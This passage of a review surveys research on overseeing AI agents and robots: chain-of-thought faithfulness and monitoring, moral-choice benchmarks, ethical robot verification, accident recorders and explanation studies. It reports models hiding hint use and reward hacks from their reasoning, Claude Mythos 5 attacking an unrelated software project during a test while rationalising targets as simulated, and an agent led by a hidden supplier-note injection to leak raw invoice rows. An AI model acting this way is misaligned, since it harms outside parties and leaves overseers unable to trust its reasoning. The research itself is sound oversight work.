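| unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| all five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The last column comes from a program that searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other language models. Its results differ most from Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts on the professor. Nearly every chain of thought mentioned him, but Sonnet had to judge whether the answer depended on his opinion, and found that it did in only about half the cases. A model can mention the professor and then present the answer as its own conclusion. An overseer cares about whether the answer depended on his opinion, which is much harder to judge than whether the model mentioned him.

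The choice of judge also affects which models look trustworthy. Young's figures don't support his description of the ranking as stable across the two methods. Qwen3.5-27B came seventh according to Sonnet, with 68.3 percent, and first by the other method, with 98.9. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think fell from third place to ninth. The models that Sonnet ranked first and last moved little. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale came second by the other method, and Seed-1.6-Flash came last by both, with 39.7 and 37.1 percent. The models' size made little difference.

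DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 percent of the hints that influenced its answers, nearly twice the figure from 2025. Young's hints were more explicit and his judge applied a broader standard, so the increase doesn't show that the model had become more open about using hints.

In some of the silent cases, the model may also have had nothing to acknowledge, since models sometimes change their answers between runs by chance. When Young only reordered the options, models switched to the suggested answer in 186 of 5,976 runs. If chance caused switches that often, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row.

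Even so, models acknowledged hints about cheating more often than hints that appealed to authority or to their own past answers. Young suggests this is because training encourages models to flag ethical violations. If so, an overseer could expect the GitLab agent to be more likely to mention a stolen password than to mention that it deferred to a confident colleague.

### What the final answer leaves out

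Reasoning models write their chain of thought as "thinking text" and then give the user a separate final answer. In the companion paper *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched each part for words connected with the hint. The 10,506 cases were nearly the same as before, with the reordered options added.

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| thinking text and final answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
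| thinking text only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| final answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The models varied widely in how often they mentioned the hint only in their thinking text. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its thinking texts and in none of its 819 final answers. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it only in its thinking text in 19.6 percent of cases.

Young calls the omission suppression, but in most of the cases from the least open models, the final answer was a single letter, which left no room for reasons. For example, Step-3.5-Flash reasoned correctly that the answer to an anatomy question was A, noted that the answer key listed C, decided to follow the key and answered "C". The prompt had asked it to select exactly one answer.

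In a more worrying case, DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about diabetic patients with catheters. Its thinking text made a medical argument for option B, but its final answer chose D, as the hint suggested, and gave a plausible physiological explanation that appeared nowhere in the thinking text. Young found this pattern by reading about 60 cases and doesn't report how common it is.

The word search is also crude. It misses paraphrases, as Young acknowledges, and it can produce false matches. "Source", "pattern" and "evaluation" each counted as related to some hint, but a long thinking text might contain them for other reasons. The gap between thinking text and final answer is so large that it is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

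### When a wrong step changes the answer

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) applied the intervention test to a wider range of problems. They took correct answers that a model had reached in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In a maths problem, they might change a 2 to a 7. In a multiple-choice question, they might insert a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. The model could then ignore the change, correct it explicitly or follow it to a wrong answer.

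The experiments used three fairly small models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The problems were school maths from GSM8K, questions from MMLU, and harder reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. For Gemma, this gave 21,238 continuations.

| Problems | Gemma's normal accuracy | Gemma ignored the change | Gemma corrected it | Gemma followed it | Llama followed it | DeepSeek model followed it |
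|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| school maths | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| harder reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma's written steps seem to have mattered little in school maths and much more in harder problems. But Jia and Mu had altered numbers in the maths problems and inserted false claims in the harder ones, so the type of change could have caused the difference. They then tried false claims in school maths, and Gemma followed only 6.5 percent of them. When they altered numbers in a hard arithmetic task, Gemma followed 64.5 percent of the changes.

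The 64.5 percent figure comes from one task, but altering numbers in two other hard tasks, on logic and counting, misled Gemma less than 20 percent of the time. The 29 subjects within MMLU are better evidence because their questions all have the same format. Gemma followed 7.5 percent of the changes in high-school psychology and 53.7 percent in global facts.

Human checks found the same trend, but less steep. Two annotators reviewed 500 continuations and always agreed on whether the model had followed the change. They found that the scoring program had marked some correct answers to the harder reasoning problems as wrong. In a random sample, they judged that the model had followed the change in none of the school maths cases, 15 percent of the MMLU cases and 24 percent of the harder reasoning problems.

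The model derived from DeepSeek-R1 followed far fewer changes. Jia and Mu attribute this to its training in reasoning, which seems to have taught it to check its steps. They didn't test any large models, so the pattern may differ in the agents companies now deploy.

Jia and Mu are pessimistic about monitoring because on easy tasks the written steps don't determine the answer, so flagging an error in them may raise a false alarm, and on hard tasks the model follows its errors before anyone can intervene. The point about hard tasks is weaker for agents that use tools, because a guard can read the reasoning before the tool call runs. A model that ignores an altered step also hasn't necessarily written false reasons. It may have corrected the step, as a person might correct a misprint in their own calculation.

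### Moral language and moral choices

Multiple-choice questions have correct answers, but an overseer often wants to know whether an agent is following a norm. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the case of Heinz, who could steal a drug to save his dying wife. A language model graded more than 600 responses on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral development, which ranges from avoiding punishment to following universal principles.

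The grader placed 86 percent of the responses in the top two stages, compared with about 20 percent for people. Small models scored nearly as high as large ones, and scores hardly varied from one dilemma to another. Kasat and colleagues suggest that models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without reasoning that way. They call this moral ventriloquism, but acknowledge that their data can't prove it and that the grader may favour such language because it was trained to approve of it.

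In most models, the stated reasons broadly matched the choices. In a few, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, the justifications scored at a high stage while the choices seemed to fit a lower one. This mismatch is hard to interpret, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and a person at any stage could argue for or against stealing the drug. Kasat and colleagues also didn't alter the reasons to see whether the choices would change. Their more useful result for an overseer is that nearly every model produces principled language, so you can learn little about a model from it.

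*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when following a norm uses up a resource. Nine language models drove tractors on a simulated farm. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took 2 units. The tractors had enough fuel to spare every animal. Under one set of instructions, the crew was scored on crops and teamwork. Another set added morality as a third criterion, without defining it or mentioning animals.

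Six of the models could be compared with and without the moral instruction while reasoning was on. They drove over between 85 and 100 percent of the animals in their way without the instruction. With it, five drove over less than 6 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drove over 39 percent. Brazilek and colleagues then switched off reasoning in two of the six.

| Model | Instructions | Animals driven over, reasoning on | Animals driven over, reasoning off |
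|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | moral | 4.5% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | neutral | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | moral | 5.4% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | neutral | 91.0% | 98.3% |

Without reasoning, the moral instruction had little effect on Haiku. It had some effect on GPT-5 mini, but much less than with reasoning. Reasoning without the instruction didn't save many animals either. The two models apparently needed to reason to apply a vague norm to a particular pig.

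This is good evidence that reasoning changed what the models did, but not that the particular reasons they wrote were decisive, because removing the whole chain of thought can't show which parts of it mattered. A more precise test would change only the sentence about what a moral agent would do.

The written reasons changed along with the behaviour. Haiku described a pig as a living creature that a moral agent would avoid harming when it had the moral instructions, but called it "just an obstacle" under the neutral ones. The reasoning also helped explain why Gemini spared fewer animals than the other models. When Brazilek and colleagues removed four points about the tractor's controls from the instructions, the rate at which Gemini killed animals fell from 39 percent to about 4. With those points included, Gemini cited the rule that tractors flatten obstacles in 61 percent of the cases where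 it killed an animal, and morality in 18 percent. An overseer who read this reasoning could have guessed which part of the instructions to rewrite.

Other patterns were visible only in the models' actions. All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, and their messages to the crew don't explain why. The moral instruction didn't stop the models from taking the neighbour's corn. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the instruction affected the treatment of animals because the models were asked about each animal directly, but never whether taking the corn was acceptable.

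A model can also judge an action harmful and still do it. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by someone unconnected with the test. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then studied the model in simulated versions of the test. They found that it often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In its reasoning, the model often gave invalid grounds for concluding that the targets were simulated, and the researchers warn that this could make monitoring harder.

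### Why monitors still read the reasoning

The best argument for reading chains of thought is that a monitor only needs text that often reveals when something is wrong, not a complete or accurate account of how the model decided. Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that chains of thought can be highly informative even if they are unfaithful.

Young's word counts support this. A monitor that read only the final answers would have found signs of the hint in 33 percent of cases, and one that also read the thinking text would have found them in 88 percent. If the GitLab agent writes that it is deleting the dataset to hide a mistake, the overseer has good reason to stop it, even if the agent had other motives it didn't mention.

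Jia and Mu conclude that a trace is useful only where it affects the answer. That seems too strong, because a model could ignore an altered step and still have written truthfully that it was following a leaked answer key. But their results are somewhat encouraging for monitoring difficult tasks, where models seem to depend more on what they write. An agent may find it hard to plan something complicated without leaving signs in its reasoning. This advantage could shrink as models improve and find more tasks easy.

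Supporters of this kind of monitoring accept that it may not last. In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues from many organisations called it a "new and fragile opportunity". As Young recounts, they warned that rewarding only correct final answers does nothing to keep a model's reasoning readable or faithful. Yanda Chen and colleagues had found a sign of this problem. When models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, their written reasoning mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time.

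A chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is therefore weak evidence that an agent is following its rules, so the overseer still needs a guard that checks the action itself. Young suggests monitoring the network's internal activity to catch influences that the model never writes down. Jia and Mu tried this by training classifiers on Gemma's activity. One predicted whether Gemma would ignore an altered step with 79.4 percent accuracy, compared with about 67 percent for always guessing that it would. On a smaller sample with human labels, its accuracy was 66.7 percent, only 6 points better than guessing.

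## Robots that record ethical decisions for accident investigators

A chain of thought is hard to rely on because the network that writes the reasons also makes the choice. A group of British researchers instead writes a robot's ethical choices as a short program of readable rules, checks the program before the robot runs, and records its steps so that investigators can reconstruct a decision after an accident.

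### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The program is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a design based on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman. Its beliefs are its information, possibly wrong, about its surroundings. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. A courier robot might believe that the lift is out of order, desire to deliver a parcel to the third floor and intend to reach the ramp.

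In each cycle, the agent updates its beliefs from the sensors, drops any goals it has achieved, and looks for a rule whose condition is true given its beliefs and goals. It then carries out that rule, which may move the robot or change the agent's beliefs. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues built such an agent in Python in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. If several rules apply, their agent uses the first one in its list. A log of the beliefs and the chosen rule is therefore enough to work out why the agent acted as it did.

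### Stepping in front of someone

Suppose a robot is on its way to a target when it sees a person walking towards a hole. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes an ethical layer, a component that simulates each action the robot could take and scores the predicted outcome: 0 for being safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. The person would fall in if the robot carried on, so the layer chooses to have the robot step into the person's path and collide with them, although it normally avoids bumping into people. The layer compares the scores for people first, and considers the robot's own safety only to decide between actions that are equally good for them.

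An earlier version ran on small wheeled robots, with other robots playing the people. It diverted a single "person" from danger every time. When there were two, it saved at least one in about 58 percent of runs and both in 9 percent.

Bremner and colleagues used two small humanoid robots, one of which played a person. Their arena contained a dangerous object, A, and a safe one, B. In one trial, the robot playing the person walked towards A while the other robot was heading for B. The person would have been in danger if the other robot had gone to either object, so a planning program proposed three points where it could meet the person on the way to A.

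| Option | Predicted effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| go to A | person gets too close to A | rejected |
| go to B | person gets too close to A | rejected |
| first meeting point | person stays safe; robot gets fairly close to A | chosen |
| second meeting point | person stays safe; robot gets closer to A | rejected |
| third meeting point | person gets too close to A | rejected |

The robot approached, the "person" stopped, and the robot went on to B. The layer repeated its comparison about once a second, which helped correct errors in the predicted walking times.

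The order of comparison comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put protecting people first, obeying them second and protecting the robot itself third. Bremner and colleagues chose these laws as a familiar test case and don't recommend them for real robots.

The rescue worked partly because the robot playing the person always stopped when something came within half a metre. A real person might have walked around the obstacle. The simulation also assumed that people walk in straight lines towards objects and don't know which ones are dangerous.

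### Checking every run

A model checker is a program that explores every possible run of another program. Whenever the agent is about to receive information, the checker supplies one possible input and follows the agent to the end of its reasoning. It then goes back and tries another input, until it has covered them all.

Dennis and colleagues checked their ethical layer with four possible actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes, such as the person falling into the hole or the robot colliding with something, which gives 2¹⁶ (65,536) cases. The checker confirmed that the layer selects an action it predicts will leave the person in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action.

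Bremner and colleagues proved a similar property for the humanoid robot. In words, whenever the robot chooses a task, either that task doesn't put the person in significant danger or the alternative puts them in greater danger. (The printed formula seems to have the two tasks the wrong way round. Read literally, it would forbid the robot to choose the task that is safer for the person. This is probably a misprint, but it shows why an overseer should read the formula as well as the claim that someone has proved it.)

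With two tasks to choose from, the check covered 1,192 states and took 43 seconds. With three, the researchers stopped it unfinished after a week. After they excluded some impossible inputs, it finished in 64 hours and covered about 1.7 million states. The robot in the trial had five options. The property compares only two tasks at a time, so it probably holds for five as well, but the check didn't cover that case.

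The excluded inputs were cycles, such as task 1 being safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. In a cycle no task is best, so the agent chooses none. Bremner and colleagues argue in a supplement that real distances can't form such a cycle. They also assume that two tasks never have exactly the same distance or time. The agent selects a task only if it beats every other, so a complete tie would leave the robot without a task.

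### Correct choices and bad results

As with the courier, the proof assumes that the robot's information is correct. In the trials, four cameras tracked reflective markers on the robots and objects, and the simulation used their positions to calculate distances. An error in the tracking or the simulation could still let the person get hurt. Bremner and colleagues accept this limit and aim to show that the robot's "actions are taken for the right reasons". They also point to a method for checking the proof's assumptions while a robot is working, so that the robot can react when those assumptions no longer hold.

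A robot can also fail to protect people when its information is accurate. Dennis and colleagues simulated a robot and two people on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. They proved that the robot would keep either person out of the hole if it believed the person was in danger and had a safe path to them. But one of the two fell in with a probability of about 72 percent. The robot's first move took it to a corner near its target, which put the hole between the robot and that person. The layer evaluates only one action at a time, so it couldn't detect that this move would prevent a rescue later.

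The rules may also be wrong. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a simulated smart home that would not evacuate people from a fire at night. Its designers had given people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The total was positive, but the home followed a version of the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as a means to a good one. People needed the lights on to leave, so the home ruled out evacuation.

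Dennis and Fisher conclude that it isn't enough for the people affected to approve a list of rules, since many would have missed this. They also recommend checking specific scenarios, for example that the home always evacuates when there is a fire. Such a check can reveal a bad rule if someone thinks of the right scenario.

### A flight recorder for robots

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, since proof can't rule out accidents. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The recorder only receives data and cannot affect the robot. When its storage is full, it overwrites the oldest entries.

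| Data | Suggested interval |
|---|---|
| motor positions and short-range sensors | every 2 seconds |
| camera images | every 10 seconds |
| commands from users and the robot's replies | whenever they occur |

A robot moving at walking pace could cover more than two metres between sensor entries, so a designer may need to shorten these intervals.

The draft also has a field for the robot's decision, with a four-digit code and a short reason. In its example, a wheeled robot records code 0020 and the reason "obstacle detected". A note explains that the robot was turning left to avoid something on its right, but the record doesn't include this. Manufacturers or operators choose what the codes mean, so investigators would need their list of codes. The decision, sensor and motor fields are all optional, and a robot that records a decision may leave the reason blank, so a recorder could meet the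 draft standard without containing anything about why the robot acted.

The recorder on Bremner and colleagues' humanoid robot stored much more. For each decision, it kept the positions of the robots and objects, the options, their predicted outcomes, the agent's beliefs, the rule it used and the results of the comparisons. An investigator could see that the robot rejected the second meeting point because it was closer to A, and could rerun the comparison to check.

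Investigators need other evidence even when a robot keeps a good log. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, illustrate this with a fictional case in which a woman called Rose falls in her kitchen and her care robot doesn't raise the alarm. The log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub and that its sensors were producing errors, but it contains no record of the fall. A cleaner tells the investigators that she regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged the sensors. The investigators then draw a graph of causes, testing each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one.

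### The exoskeleton accident

In February 2024, researchers staged an accident at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and had volunteers investigate it. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, describe the exercise. The robot was a powered exoskeleton that helps its wearer bend their arms and lift loads. Volunteers played six people:

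- Paul, a warehouse worker wearing the exoskeleton
- Mike, his co-worker and supervisor
- a second supervisor
- a senior manager
- a paramedic
- an expert representing the manufacturer

Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole story in advance. The others knew their own parts and improvised what they said. The two investigators, one of them a professor with expertise in accident investigation, arrived after the performance. They knew what type of robot was involved but not what had happened.

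In the story, Paul and Mike argue and scuffle while storing boxes. Mike falls and hurts his back. He says Paul used the exoskeleton's extra strength to push him, which Paul denies. Mike goes home. Paul's manager and colleagues urge him to take a break, but he carries on without waiting for another supervisor. A box then falls on his face and knocks him out. Paul later says the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from protecting his face. The manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

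The organisers had cut the exoskeleton's power as planned. For safety, they did this while Paul wasn't moving a box, and they paused the performance to help him into position on the floor.

The recorder was meant to store 12 values every second. Six were readings from the sensors that detect muscle activity in the wearer's arms and the resulting signals to the motors. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. On the day, an unplanned fault kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log.

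The investigators inspected the scene, interviewed all six people and then read the log. They realised that there had been two accidents.

| Question | What the log showed | What witnesses supplied | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | no arm movement by the exoskeleton during the scuffle | the argument and physical contact; conflicting accounts of a push | perhaps not, with low confidence |
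| Why did the box fall on Paul? | every value dropped to zero | Paul was working unsupervised against advice; the exoskeleton stopped responding | power failed, with high confidence |

Confidence about the push was low mainly because the muscle data was missing. Even with that data, the log would have been weak evidence, because a shove can last less than a second and Paul could have pushed with his shoulder.

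For the second accident, the log supported Paul's account over the manager's. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros in the log unambiguous evidence of a power failure, but they also report that a recorder fault could have produced them. Witnesses helped settle the question. Paul said the exoskeleton had stopped responding, and in the story the paramedic struggles to move his arm because the device is stiff. To remove this doubt in future, the investigators suggested a regular "heartbeat" entry confirming that the robot is on and working.

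They made four recommendations to prevent similar accidents. Co-workers should keep a minimum distance from the wearer, and a manager's instruction to stop work should be binding. The exoskeleton should not freeze under a load when its power fails, and an alarm should warn the wearer if the muscle sensors stop working.

The two investigators, neither of whom was an expert on exoskeletons, found the log hard to interpret and wanted a tool that could plot or replay its values. They thought they should have read the log before the interviews so that they could ask better questions, but they also saw a risk in doing so, because logs can be persuasive even though they record only part of what happened.

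The exercise shows that a simple log can help settle a dispute between witnesses. Because it is a single case without a comparison group, it can't show how much the log helped the investigators. It also didn't test a record of ethical decisions, because the exoskeleton only amplifies its wearer's movements.

### Explanations for different people

Accident investigators have time to study a log, but an operator may need an answer at once. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose a design for both needs, though they had not yet built it. A BDI agent makes the robot's main decisions, and a second program, the explainer, answers questions about them. All of the robot's information passes through these two components, so the explainer can use any of it.

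One example is a wheeled robot that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. It skips point B and goes to point C, and the operator asks why. The explainer reports that the sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B. It could also show a picture of the obstacle so that the operator could check whether the agent's belief was true.

An inspector could also ask why the robot can't go to a point that is too close to a waste drum. The explainer would have the agent consider the instruction without carrying it out, and report the rule that blocks it. This would let the inspector test a safety rule without putting the robot near the drum. But each question covers only one situation, unlike a model checker, which covers every situation in its model.

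IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets separate requirements for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. It was still a draft when Bremner and colleagues cited it, and the engineering association IEEE published the final version in 2022. For each group, the standard grades a system's transparency from 0 to 5. For users, a manual might be enough for a low grade, while higher grades require a system that can explain what it just did or what it would do in another situation. Accident investigators need recorded data instead, so a robot can score well for one group and badly for another.

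### If a neural network had made the choice

All these records would still be useful for a robot with a learned policy, but they would explain less.

| Record | If readable rules made the choice | If a neural network made the choice |
|---|---|---|
| sensor readings and movements | what happened | what happened |
| predicted outcomes of the options | what the choice was based on | what it was based on only if the network used those predictions |
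| beliefs and the rule used | why the robot chose the action | nothing comparable |
| decision code and reason | a summary that the other records can confirm | the decision, with a reason that needs separate testing |

If a robot used a network only to predict outcomes, its log would still explain most of each decision. Suppose a network predicts where people will walk, and readable rules choose the robot's task. If the robot lets someone reach the hole, the log might show that the network predicted the person would turn left. An investigator could compare this prediction with the person's actual path and locate the fault, though the log wouldn't explain why the network was wrong.

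If a network chooses the task itself, the investigator would have to change a fact and watch the result, as with the courier's lamps. For example, the investigator could replay the recorded scene with the person moved away from the hole. This requires the same version of the network and the exact inputs it received. A camera image every ten seconds would rarely be enough, and the 2022 draft makes even the robot's version number optional.

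Researchers disagree about how much of a robot may safely depend on such networks. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues argue in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) that learned methods are probably too opaque for critical systems, even if only low-level parts use them. Luckcuck and colleagues allow networks for limited functions such as recognising objects in images. Their position seems more practical, since a robot that works among people usually needs learned vision, but the log should then keep the images too.

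A robot's decisions can still be readable when it has learned its rules. Charisi and colleagues describe a system that learns ethical preferences from example cases and expresses them as explicit rules. The delivery robot on the bridge also learned its rules, from a judge's feedback. A recorder could store which of these rules the robot applied, just as it would for rules written by an engineer, and a model checker could examine them before the robot was used. Each time the robot learned something new, engineers would need to repeat the check, and the recorder would need to record which set of rules was in force.

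## Whether explanations help people judge a robot

An explanation helps an overseer only if people who read it judge the robot better than people who don't. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) compared people who read an agent's reasons with people who saw only what it did. The explanations came from a program for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, the type Bremner and colleagues used for their robot.

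### Why the agent fetched its own card

Winikoff's main example is an agent that wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen, decent coffee from its colleague Ann if she is in her office, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, and the agent can use its own or a colleague's.

These options form a goal-plan tree. "Get coffee" is at the top, with the three options below it. The kitchen option has three steps: get a staff card, go to the kitchen and get the coffee. The first step branches again, into the agent's own card and a colleague's card. At some points the agent has to choose one branch, and at others it has to complete them all.

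Suppose Ann is out, the agent has money, both cards are available, and the agent gets its own. Someone asks why. The program climbs from that action to the top of the tree and collects three kinds of factor:

- **Desires** are the goals that the action served. The program skips any goal where the agent had to choose a branch, because "get kitchen coffee" is more informative than "get coffee".
- **Beliefs** are the conditions that made the action possible, and the unmet conditions that ruled out other options.
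- **Valuings** are preferences for the chosen option over others that were available.

This gives six factors.

| Factor | Kind | Why the program includes it | Relevant to "why not a colleague's card?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | desire | the action served this goal | no |
| I had my own card | belief | the action required it | yes |
| A staff card was available | belief | the kitchen option required it | no |
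| Ann was not in her office | belief | this ruled out her coffee | no |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | valuing | both cards were available | yes |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | valuing | the agent could have paid | no |

People who ask "why?" often have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation answers "why did you do this instead of that?" If someone asks why the agent didn't get a colleague's card, the program climbs the tree from both actions until the paths meet at "get a staff card". It drops the factors above that point because they would have been the same with either card. The remaining two factors are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

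If the person doesn't name an alternative, the program keeps any factor that would matter for at least one possible alternative. The coffee agent's answer would then contain all six factors again, because the agent could have gone to the shop.

Winikoff also generated 1,000 random trees and compared the two kinds of explanation. Once the full explanations had more than about ten factors, they could keep growing while the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length.

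Both kinds are faithful if the agent really chooses its actions using the tree. But like the delivery robot's graph, they don't show whether the agent's beliefs are true.

### Pancakes and a rescue drone

The experiment was an online survey in which people read descriptions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three scenarios. Winikoff received 161 responses. He excluded 30 because people had failed attention checks, such as a question about making autonomous systems out of cheese, and another 27 for inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104.

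The survey randomly assigned each person to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. In one scenario, the robot mixed the ingredients by hand. The full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and had no mixer. The contrastive explanation was only that it had no mixer.

After each set of three scenarios, people answered several questions about how much they trusted the system. The median scores below are on a scale from 1 to 5.

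| System | Contrastive explanation | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 or 3.17 |
| rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The last column has two values because the paper is inconsistent. Winikoff gives 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.17 for the drone when he compares full with contrastive explanations, but swaps these values when he compares full explanations with none. The order of the three groups is the same either way. People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.042 for the drone). Trust with either kind of explanation did not differ significantly from trust with none, so this test doesn't support Winikoff's later remark that full explanations reduced trust compared with none.

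After each scenario, the survey also asked whether the system had done what it should. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read full explanations were less confident of this than people who had read none (p = 0.010 and 0.012). In one, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and in the other, a drone with a low battery flew towards a charging station. Winikoff's correction seems to cover the comparisons among the three groups within a scenario, but not the repetition over six scenarios. Correcting strictly for that too would put both results slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

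Winikoff suspects, plausibly, that long or complex explanations lower people's confidence, but people didn't always prefer the shorter ones. When everyone compared the two versions at the end, they preferred the contrastive explanation in the first two pancake scenarios and the full one in the two scenarios just described. The drone's contrastive explanation was that it flew to the station instead of charging because it hadn't arrived yet, which doesn't mention the low battery. Winikoff suggests that people may dislike a contrastive explanation if it addresses an alternative they hadn't considered.

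### Trust in systems that behaved properly

The robot and the drone behaved sensibly in all six scenarios, so more trust was always the better response. An explanation that made people trust any robot would have scored just as well as one that helped them tell good robots from bad ones. The lower confidence after full explanations is also hard to interpret. Those readers may have been confused, or they may have been examining the decision more closely, which would be useful if the robot had made a mistake.

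The survey did contain something close to a fault, apparently by accident. In the last two scenarios, the drone was delivering supplies, but its full explanation included a task to guide the first responder. Participants weren't asked whether they noticed this error. They rated the quality of these explanations about the same as the contrastive ones, which didn't contain the error, so there is no sign that it bothered them.

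To find out whether explanations help overseers, researchers need to include wrong decisions and count both how often overseers accept wrong decisions and how often they reject right ones. If researchers counted only the wrong decisions accepted, an overseer who rejected everything would look perfect.

### Approving an agent's next step

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with tool-using agents in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so the reviewer needs to know how the agent made the file.

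Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which would break the user's rule. Each volunteer saw one of four screens, with 20 people per screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| description and exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
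| exact details, the user's rule and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| the same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen showed a short statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The reviewer had to decide whether this broke the rule.

The record was faithful to the agent's actions because a separate recorder captured the tool calls and their effects without relying on the agent's own account. But like the guards' traces, it didn't show why the agent chose those actions.

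People who saw the log and the rule approved far fewer unsafe requests than people who saw only a short description, and only slightly fewer harmless ones. This is good evidence that the extra information helped, but not that the log alone was responsible, because the third screen introduced the user's rule and the log together. A reviewer who can't see the rule may not realise that a request breaks it.

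The benefit of organising the facts is less certain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that organising them reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

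The statements in the experiment were also correct, but in a separate test, the program that would supply them detected 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and reported insufficient evidence for 6. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers, but haven't yet tested this. Reviewers might also be less alert in ordinary work, where far fewer than half the requests would be unsafe.

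### An adviser that displayed its own miscalculations

A faithful trace can still contain a mistake that the overseer needs to find. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice such mistakes. Seventy-three students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 150 missions, with advice from a program that was right 80 percent of the time. The better choice depended on each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, and on conditions such as rain.

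On some missions, the students saw only how much weight the program gave to each of these. On others, they also saw its calculations, including which conditions it had included and how they changed each score. When the program gave bad advice, it had left out a condition or miscalculated its effect, and the fuller display showed the error. If it left out rain, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the calculation.

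Students accepted correct advice 92 percent of the time with the fuller display and 88 percent of the time without it. The fuller display didn't lead them to reject wrong advice significantly more often, and it made them more inclined to agree with the program overall. The mistakes were on the screen, but the students had at most 24 seconds to find them.

In a third set of missions, students could choose their display. They asked for the fuller one only 39 percent of the time, mostly for missions that looked difficult, and their decisions were no more accurate than with a display they hadn't chosen.

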